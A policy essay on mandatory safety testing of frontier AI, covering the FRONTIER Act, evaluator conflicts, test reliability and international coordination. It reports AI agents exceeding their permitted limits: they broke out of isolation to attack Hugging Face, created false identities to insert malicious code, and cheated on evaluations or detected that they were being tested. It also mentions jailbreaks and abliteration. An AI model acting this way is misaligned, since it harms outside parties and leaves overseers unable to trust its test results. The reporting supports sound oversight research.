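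The FRONTIER Act partly met these objections. It would override state rules for AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the override is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. The override is narrower than the one in the June draft, which would have ended after three years, but it has no expiry date.

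In the short run, the FRONTIER Act would require more of the largest developers than California or New York does, because it adds audits, verifiers and emergency orders. It also counts each day of a violation separately, while California's $1 million maximum applies to the whole violation. The longer-term danger is that the bill would stop California from requiring the independent testing that its governor recommended in November 2026.

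A state might still be able to require developers to run a minimum number of tests themselves, because the three areas don't clearly include a company's own testing. But the state would struggle to enforce this requirement if it couldn't make companies disclose the results or let outsiders check them. A federal law could avoid this problem by setting a minimum standard and letting states add to it.

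Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the override. It also criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations, which matters because employees may be the first to know that a company has skipped a test it promised.

### Where the proposals stand

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. In the Senate, the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill looked like the best chance for a law in 2026, even as disagreements grew over how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Talks on the bill had stalled by the end of September, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett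 and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, and Cantwell is well placed to lead the Commerce Committee. This makes mandatory testing more likely and a broad override of state laws less likely, since House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours of its release. But President Trump can veto a bill, and his administration wants both an override and light rules. A compromise might give him a national standard in return for real testing requirements.

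Even a law passed early in 2027 would take time to change how companies test. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first minimum requirements would be due after six months and developers' safety plans after a year. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on the work.

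## Who would run the tests, and are the tests good enough to enforce?

Different proposals before Congress would assign the testing to the Energy Department, NIST, or verifiers that developers hire. This choice matters as much as how long the tests last. Suppose a law made Companies A and B each test for six months, but the tests missed every serious danger. The law would end the race over testing time, since A would no longer lose customers to B by testing longer, but the public would be no safer.

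A model's developer, a government body, or a licensed private evaluator can run the tests. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act don't exist yet, so the last row of the table describes private evaluators as they work today.

| Tester | Access | Staff | Time allowed | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything, including training and internal use | Its own safety teams | As long as the company chooses | The developer |
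| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release, by agreement; no details of their training | About 100 | From three working days to eight days on recent Claude models | The government, £66 million a year |
| US testing center | Models before release, by agreement | Less than a third of the UK institute's | Whatever the company agrees to | The government, $10 million to $15 million a year |
| Private evaluators | Whatever the developer grants | Often a handful of people per project | Days or weeks before a release; six weeks to four months in a new OpenAI pilot | The developer in some cases; METR accepts only access and free computing |

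### What each tester can see

A developer sees far more than any outsider, because it controls the training and can watch its own staff use the model. Outsiders have usually tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that safety also depends on how well the company monitors its models. Nobody can measure that by testing only the model.

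According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Outsiders who tested only final versions would never have seen it. But developers can miss problems even with full access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

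Government testers have no product to sell. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the largest, says its funding is £66 million a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. They published their findings on Anthropic's original Mythos model six days after the company announced it. But AISI has no regulatory power and gets no information about how companies train their models. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies.

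The US center, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at $15 million by adding half of a two-year government loan. The center has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's focus as "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and does not list loss of control over a model.

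The center is also exposed to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reports. By November it had no permanent leader, and its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which some people expect to bring the center more influence and money. But if a minimum testing standard relied on the center, a president who wanted a favored company's model on the market could pressure the staff testing it.

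More money would not solve everything. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that the government struggles to recruit testing experts because they can easily earn more in the private sector.

The European Union gives outside experts more influence than Britain or the United States, where testers can only report what they find and hope that someone acts on it. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June 2026, that can formally alert the European Commission to a dangerous model. An alert lets the Commission use its powers to investigate.

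Private evaluators can pay better salaries than a government, but they depend on developers for access and often for money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts access and free use of models but takes no payment for its evaluations. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had paid some private consultants to test its o3 model, and that payment did not depend on what they found.

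In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, work inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo will have six people there for four months to look for models that try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

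This is much more time than outsiders normally get before a release. Still, the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A law could give every evaluator this right with little burden, so the public could see which dangers a tester had no chance to check.

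### Tests that need safety rules of their own

In the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave AI agents hacking exercises, some of them impossible to solve as intended. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

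About two weeks later, agents also misbehaved during tests at the UK institute. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent created false identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

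Testers switch off safeguards to learn what a model can do at its most dangerous, so a law that required more testing would lead to more experiments without safeguards. AISI now makes its staff justify any internet access, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each exercise has a legitimate solution. A minimum testing standard should impose similar rules on every tester. Containment takes time and money, and a developer in a hurry would have a reason to skimp on it if the law specified only which tests to run.

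The Decoder reports that METR also wants companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or reviewing the investigations.

### When evaluators compete for customers

If developers choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluators can end up in a race of their own, competing for customers by testing less strictly. Suppose two licensed firms offer the same required test. The strict firm finds problems that delay three launches in ten, while the lenient one delays one in ten. A developer that loses $80 million from each delay expects to lose $24 million per launch with the strict firm and $8 million with the lenient one, so it would pay up to $16 million more to hire the lenient firm. The strict firm then has to relax its testing or lose its customers, and the standard falls in practice even though the law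 hasn't changed.

There is little direct evidence of this among AI evaluators so far. But METR's investigation of the July attack shows how dependence on a developer can affect even an evaluator that charges nothing. METR used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the work.

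METR wrote in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. It had worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this worry "impacted judgment calls" about drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that also depended on fees from OpenAI would have had another reason to be lenient.

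The investigators also needed an OpenAI model to read the agents' records, because there were too many for people to read in six days. According to TNW, they could not rule out that the model had misled them, since a version of it had taken part in the attack.

Older industries have more experience with these conflicts. Companies that issue bonds, for example, usually pay the agencies that rate them. In 2011 the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The commission blamed flawed computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, and Moody's drive for market share.

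The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. One of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, and a congressional investigation found that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest. An AI regulator that delegated testing to developers because they know their models best would run the same risk.

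One remedy is for a regulator to assign the evaluators and pay them from a common fund. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tried this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories had hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

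The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that assigning auditors would have worked on its own. AI evaluators would also be harder to check than pollution auditors, because there is no agreed instrument for measuring how dangerous a model is. But assigning evaluators would at least stop developers from choosing one with an easy test.

The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing, which lets a regulator exclude the worst evaluators. But the big credit-rating agencies had official recognition before 2008 and still gave top ratings to bad securities. A regulator would also have to check the work of the private evaluators it licensed, which a government institute could do by retesting a random sample of the models they had passed. This may be the best use of a small public staff, because lenient evaluators would risk their licenses whenever they passed a model too easily, and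 strict evaluators would then lose less business to them.

The law could also make evaluators liable for careless work. This would discourage lenient testing for ordinary harms, but a firm with a few dozen employees couldn't pay for a catastrophe. It would need insurance, and insurers might refuse to cover it. The early version of California's SB 813 that favored certified developers in lawsuits would have encouraged lenient testing by making an easy certificate more valuable. The bill's sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

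### What a regulator needs from a test

A regulator that punishes a company for failing a test should be able to show that a second tester would reach the same result. This is difficult because the result depends on how much computing power the tester uses. The UK institute found that raising the usual limits changes both an agent's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve (AISI). It warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A law that didn't specify how much computing power to use would let a company make its model look safer by testing it with less.

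Tests with too few runs can also miss rare failures. In the UK incident, unauthorised actions occurred in nine of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate is one in 35 and runs are independent, a tester who ran the exercise ten times would have a 75 percent chance of seeing no unauthorised actions.

A legal pass mark also has to correspond to some level of harm. Scores on a set of hacking exercises can show that one model is more capable than another, but not how high a model must score before a criminal could use it to shut down a hospital. Experiments that measure how much a model helps novices come closer to measuring harm, but someone still has to decide how much help the law should allow.

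Safeguards may be easier to regulate, because a law could set the number of hours they must withstand expert attack. The GPT-5.5 safeguards that the UK institute broke in six hours would have failed a ten-hour standard. The standard would also need to specify the attackers' skills and tools, since a better team would break through sooner.

Developers can also train a model to do well on a known test. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95 percent on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. A regulator could keep its questions secret, but a company that failed would then have trouble challenging the result, so a court or independent panel would need to see the questions in confidence. Testers who access a model through the developer's servers risk revealing their questions to the developer.

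Models can undermine a test. In July 2026 the UK institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations (AISI). In April an agent in one of its sealed test environments identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

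Running more tests is better for finding random failures than for finding hidden goals. If a model fails at random in 1 percent of runs, 300 runs have a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault. But if it misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test, even 3,000 runs of a recognisable test may show nothing. Testers are more likely to find hidden goals if they can read the model's reasoning or observe the model during training and everyday use, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI.

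### What a pass is worth

A pass is weaker evidence of safety when the test misses more of the dangerous models. Suppose the test never fails a safe model, and developers submit 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Each model then has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before testing.

| Share of dangerous models the test misses | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
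|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 905 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 90 | 990 | 9.1% |

If a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, passing a test that misses 20 percent of dangerous models lowers that chance to about 2 percent, so the test is still useful. Passing a test that misses 90 percent of them lowers it only to about 9 percent, so a pass is almost no evidence of safety.

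Even the useful test can do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose developers would sell untested models only to a small group of customers but sell models that pass to everyone, and that a dangerous model does ten times as much damage when it is sold to everyone. If the 100 dangerous models would do 100 units of damage without the test, the 20 that pass it would do 200.

False alarms create a different problem for a regulator. If the same test also fails 10 percent of safe models, it holds back 90 safe models along with 80 dangerous ones. More than half of the models that failed would be safe, so their developers would be right to appeal, and the regulator would struggle to defend a ban on release based on that test alone.

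Requiring a model to pass several tests helps only if the tests miss different dangerous models. If three independent tests each miss 20 percent of dangerous models, about one in 125 would pass all three. If all three miss the same models, perhaps because those models can detect when they are being tested, one in five still passes. A regulator would therefore gain more from combining different methods, such as attacks on safeguards and monitoring of internal use, than from repeating one method.

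Developers could also exploit a test's errors by repeating it. If each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of missing the danger, a company that submits the same dangerous model five times has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one pass. It could openly return to the same evaluator each time or quietly use five different ones. To prevent this, a law would have to make developers register every attempt in advance, report every result, and explain what they changed before testing again.

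## Does a national standard work if foreign rivals are not bound?

A national testing standard binds only the companies within reach of the law, even if its test catches most dangerous models. Suppose the law makes Companies A and B both test for six months, while Company C, based abroad, tests for three. A no longer loses customers to B by being careful, but both may now lose customers to C because the law makes them test for longer.

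In the United States this objection is mostly about China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". By September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules, so it evidently no longer thought Chinese competition ruled them out. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, sums up the case against regulation as "win first, tidy up later". That case assumes that a lead gained by dropping safety rules will last, that the rules slow companies a lot, and that being ahead makes a country safer even with less oversight.

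### How much of its lead a country would give up

The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If a law delayed every American release by 20 business days, the period in the EU's code of practice, American developers would still be about six months ahead. A six-month delay would reduce their lead to about one month.

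The real delay would be shorter, because developers already test their models. Outside red teams spent more than a month on GPT-5.6, so a one-month minimum might not have delayed it at all. The UK institute had Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days, so the minimum would have delayed that model more, unless Anthropic's own tests counted towards the month.

A month of required testing puts a developer only one month behind if the rule covers just public release, because work on the next model continues during the tests. If the rule also covers internal use, the delays add up. If a developer needs six months and the help of its latest model to build the next one, a month of testing at each step means that each model takes seven months, while a foreign rival still takes six. A seven-month lead would be gone after seven models, or about four years. The rival might slow down too if it relies on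 copying the leader, but the foreign-competition objection is clearly stronger against tests before internal use than against tests before public release.

Abiri argues that a lead is worth little because it doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in the thirteen months to early 2025. If rivals catch up within months, a country gains little by skipping tests to get ahead, but it also has less room for delay before it falls behind. The value of a lead depends on how many customers or how much power a country keeps after its rivals catch up, which is the same question as how long a first-mover advantage lasts between firms.

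Abiri is less convincing on the cost of rules. He cites a pilot of NIST's risk management framework in which 67 percent of participants found that it streamlined their work. He also cites a 15 percent rise in funding for financial start-ups in a "regulatory sandbox", a program that lets companies try new products under a regulator's supervision. But the NIST framework is voluntary, and a sandbox often relaxes rules for the companies in it, so we can't learn much from either about a mandatory test that keeps a finished product off the market.

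A country also has reasons to test that don't depend on what its rivals do. If an American company loses control of a model during development, Americans may be among the first victims, and a faster American program would not have protected them.

### Testing every model sold in the country

A legislature can apply the rule to any product sold in its market, regardless of the company's nationality. Company C would then have to complete the same test as A and B before selling in their home market. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers providers that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

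Such a rule reduces what a firm loses by testing but doesn't eliminate the loss, because C can still launch early in other countries. In the earlier example with a 55 percent chance of an unsafe product, a firm that tested while its rival rushed lost 0.18 of a period's full profit, or $180 million if that profit is $1 billion. If 60 percent of the firm's sales are in a market where everyone must test, it can lose only on the other 40 percent, which reduces the loss to $72 million. It would lose more if C used the data and money from its early launch abroad to improve the product it later sold in A's home market.

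Legislators also have to decide what A may do abroad. If the law forbids A to release an untested model anywhere, A is at a disadvantage in every market that has no such rule. If the law covers only domestic sales, A can match C by launching abroad first. That protects A's business, but foreign users are then the ones who discover the model's faults, and the harm from an accident abroad may spread to other countries.

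Treating domestic and foreign models alike also has a legal advantage, since trade law generally bars governments from treating imported products worse than domestic ones. China's rules on public AI services already apply to any provider serving people in mainland China.

### Models that nobody has to sell

The rule works only if somebody sells the model or runs it as a service. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so an American company can download and run them on its own computers. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model, which he called fast and cheap, for its customer-service agent. Cursor, which makes programming tools, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

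A U.S. rule requiring models to pass tests before release would not have stopped either developer from publishing its model, and nobody could have recalled the model afterwards. Fines would also work poorly against a developer with no American office or revenue.

Lawmakers could put the duty on American companies that use such models. A company that wanted to build a product on Kimi would have to show that somebody had tested it, and cloud providers could refuse to host untested models. Testers don't need the developer's permission, since they can download the model. The US testing center did this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the comparison.

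This approach would be unfair to small firms if every user had to test the model separately, because a start-up would have to pay for work that a hundred others had already done. One public test of each important open-weight model would be cheaper, and companies could rely on the result. But if a company changed the model substantially, as Cursor did, somebody would have to test it again.

A duty on businesses does not stop criminals, who can download an open-weight model, ignore the law and remove the model's safeguards. One method, called abliteration, edits the model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. Testing how long safeguards withstand attack is therefore of little use for an open-weight model, and testers have to assess how much harm the model could do without safeguards.

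A strict domestic standard may still delay misuse. If American models acquire a dangerous ability seven months before Chinese open-weight models do, safeguards on the American models can keep it from most criminals for those seven months. In that time, software companies can repair the flaws the new models find, and hospitals and governments can prepare. The standard helps less against any danger that open-weight models already pose.

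### When large markets export their rules

A country's law can spread abroad even if foreign governments don't copy it, because companies may choose to apply it everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, give the EU's data-protection law as the clearest example. Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted the EU's privacy rules to keep access to the European market, and the law influenced companies' privacy policies or government rules in at least 120 countries. The related term "California effect" comes from the state's limits on car emissions, which spread well beyond California.

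Bradford argues that the Brussels effect requires a market too big for companies to abandon, a regulator able and willing to enforce strict rules, and customers who can't be moved elsewhere. Making one product for the world must also be cheaper than making a separate version for each market.

AI testing meets the last condition only in part. A developer that has paid for a test and fixed the faults it revealed has little reason to sell a worse version elsewhere, so a European test can benefit users in Brazil. But the delay need not apply outside Europe, because a company can launch the same model in Brazil today and in Europe next month. Since the race is mostly about time, a large market's testing standard may improve models sold abroad while leaving much of the race intact.

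Companies can also avoid a market's rules by not releasing their products there. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable. A Chinese developer that earns its money at home has even less reason to follow European rules. A regulator may also hesitate to use its power if a stronger country threatens to retaliate. Abiri describes American pressure on allies in 2025 to loosen their AI rules, including a warning from Vice President JD Vance to European governments.

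Small countries have the least influence of this kind. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that being able to cut off a foreign AI model in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A developer could lose the whole Barbadian market with little effect on its business, so countries like Barbados would need to set such conditions together.

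### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose that states create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and check whether each country has put them into law and can enforce them. It would certify each country as a whole. National regulators would continue to deal with individual companies.

Trade restrictions would pressure countries to join. Members would ban imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to those countries. In the example, Company C would lose its customers in every member country unless its own government adopted the standard, so it would have a reason to lobby for adoption.

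Civil aviation already works roughly like this. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO doesn't ground airlines itself, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO standards. China recognises foreign flight crews' licenses only if the issuing country meets ICAO's minimum standards. In shipping, ports can detain or turn away vessels from countries that fail to meet international rules.

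Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually hurts the punisher too, so each government hopes that another will do it. Trager and colleagues would change this incentive by making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing the bans only by acting together. This makes the scheme stronger but also more fragile, because if one or two of the largest markets left, others might follow, and the scheme could shrink to a weaker version or collapse.

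The proposed standards go further than a testing floor. Each certified country would license three things:

- models trained with more than a set number of operations, with 10²⁴ as an example, a hundredth of California's threshold
- companies that train models with large amounts of computing power
- data centers above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips

Developers would have to submit their plans before training a model, and they or an outside tester would assess the risks. Data centers would have to refuse unlicensed projects. This would cover models that are given away, which a sales rule misses, because their developers still have to train them somewhere. It wouldn't help with models that people had already downloaded.

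Several difficulties have grown since 2023. Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI countries would begin to license AI at home, but the United States still has no national testing requirement. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the scheme would need the cooperation of a country that might itself fail certification. China might also gain little by joining. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying restricted chips, because governments also restrict them for strategic reasons. Customs officers can inspect an aircraft, but they would find it much harder to tell whether software contains a model from an uncertified country.

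The scheme covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues expect to be easier to regulate than military AI. This limit depends on being able to separate the two. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors who checked one could learn secrets about the other. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, national regulators would do most of the inspecting, so foreign inspectors would rarely need to enter a company, but the other members would have to trust a rival's regulator.

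Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and firms that would enforce common standards. They still expect the threat of exclusion from lucrative markets to persuade companies to join. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start without waiting for everyone else. A group that included the United States, the EU and Japan might be large enough to influence the rest. A group without the United States would find it harder to do so, since most of the companies it needed to bind would be American.

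### Joint tests by national institutes

Common standards require countries to get the same result when they test the same model. Government testers have worked on this since November 2024 through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

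In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They compared results on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether the model invented facts missing from a text it had been given. Small differences in method changed the scores, so a company could cite whichever country's test made its model look safest.

For the second exercise, in 2025, members wrote more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu, and gave them to two open-weight models. The prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get past the safeguards. An AI model graded the answers, but people had to check its grades because it didn't always agree with human graders. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, so a country that accepted another's certificate without testing in its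 own languages could miss dangers.

A third exercise, also in 2025, moved on to AI agents and covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. The participants aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models or judge whether any was fit for release.

This is useful groundwork, but no company had to delay a launch because of it. The exercises used models that were already public, which avoided the problem of sharing an American company's unreleased model with several foreign governments. Countries that adopt a shared minimum testing standard would have to solve that problem or let one member test on behalf of the others.

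### The Paris Call

France tried to get broader promises at a meeting on November 9, 2026. The resulting declaration, the Paris Call, commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to build a public collection of testing tools, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They also named the institutes' network as one way to make results easier to compare.

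The signatories promised independent evaluation and "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. But a developer has nothing to comply with where the authorities have set no testing standard. The developers made a looser pledge to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. A company that now gives testers three days could keep doing so and say that it had kept its word. On open-weight models, developers only acknowledged the danger that users will remove the safeguards. They made a firmer promise to build ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use.

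The number of signatories grew after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list a day later added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI signed, but no Chinese developer appears on either list. By November 23, French president Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories.

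*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration as of November 10, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and it contains no shared limits on risk. Even if the signatories went further than they promised, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing with Google, which had not signed.

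Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to access markets. That would give non-signatories a reason to join. But the principles are so loose that companies could satisfy the condition without testing any longer than they do now.

### The UN's call and the two largest AI powers

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to evaluate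 and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Guterres's call for a multilateral framework is not binding. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, and the framework will depend on his successor and on governments. The UN still has an advantage over the Paris group because nearly every country belongs to it. At its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, 111 of the participating countries were joining a discussion on AI for the first time. Many of them would buy AI, and a rule on market access gets stronger with each buyer that adopts it, but few have the staff to run their own tests. The Barbados summit called for more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity, and participants proposed regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*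 (2026). Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, the international organization could monitor companies for a country that asked it to.

A country that tests every model sold within its borders protects its people from some of the dangers, so Guterres overstated the problem when he warned, in remarks published by the UN in July, that a patchwork of incompatible rules "protects no one". Common tests would still save careful companies from repeating the same work in each market, and there would be fewer places where a careless company could launch early.

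The most important missing agreement is one between the United States and China. Their governments held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but did not agree on any common tests for civilian models. The Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while both seek the upper hand. As a modest first step, the two countries could compare test methods on open-weight models, as the institutes' network has done, since neither would have to show the other an unreleased model. This wouldn't slow any launch, but each side would learn whether the other's tests could find the dangers it worries about.

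## Could rival armed forces agree to test their AI?

Most proposals for an international testing standard leave out weapons, although armed forces have much the same problem as Companies A and B. A general who waits for the tests to finish may lose ground to an enemy who doesn't. No court can fine a foreign army for skipping a test, so rival armies would follow a common standard only if each expected to gain from it.

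### Why belief in a race can be enough

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that there was no AI arms race by the usual measure, spending. He used a definition by Michael Wallace, a scholar of arms races. Military budgets normally grow by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defense budget.

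Military spending on AI has risen since then, but Scharre's warning doesn't depend on the amount. Armies that merely believe they are in a race may field systems before testing them properly. This belief can be self-fulfilling, as Michael Horowitz and Scharre explain in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Each country deploys poorly tested systems because it fears that others will deploy first. As with competing firms, reassurance may help where distrust is the main reason for rushing, even if nobody can enforce a rule.

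Enforcement is easier inside a country. Scharre gives the example of financial markets, where computers that trade in milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", or sudden plunges in price. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too fast, and every trader has to accept them. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on any similar rule themselves.

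Better testing would not remove every danger Scharre describes. Armies may also let machines make more decisions to match an enemy's reaction speed. Weapons that work as designed could then escalate a fight before anyone has time to stop them.

### The 70 missing tests

Scharre's clearest case of skipped testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter and fly like a plane. The program planned 103 tests of a hazard called vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own turbulent air and loses lift, but ran only 33 under schedule pressure. In April 2000 an Osprey entered vortex ring state and crashed, killing 19 service members. The program manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing the program could.

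The case shows that a military may cut tests of a known and deadly hazard, but it is weak evidence about the effects of rivalry. The pressure came from a budget deadline, and Scharre mentions no foreign competitor. A strict national rule might have restored the 70 missing tests, but an agreement with Russia or China would not have.

Armed forces want reliable weapons because soldiers' lives and the outcome of battles depend on them. But they also accept accidents, which caused nearly a third of deaths among American service members from 2006 to 2020. Slow procurement doesn't guarantee careful testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

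### What the United States requires of itself

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. It applies to weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human action, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains. The directive allows these weapons if the program passes a rigorous review by senior officials or qualifies for an exemption, as cyber weapons do, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

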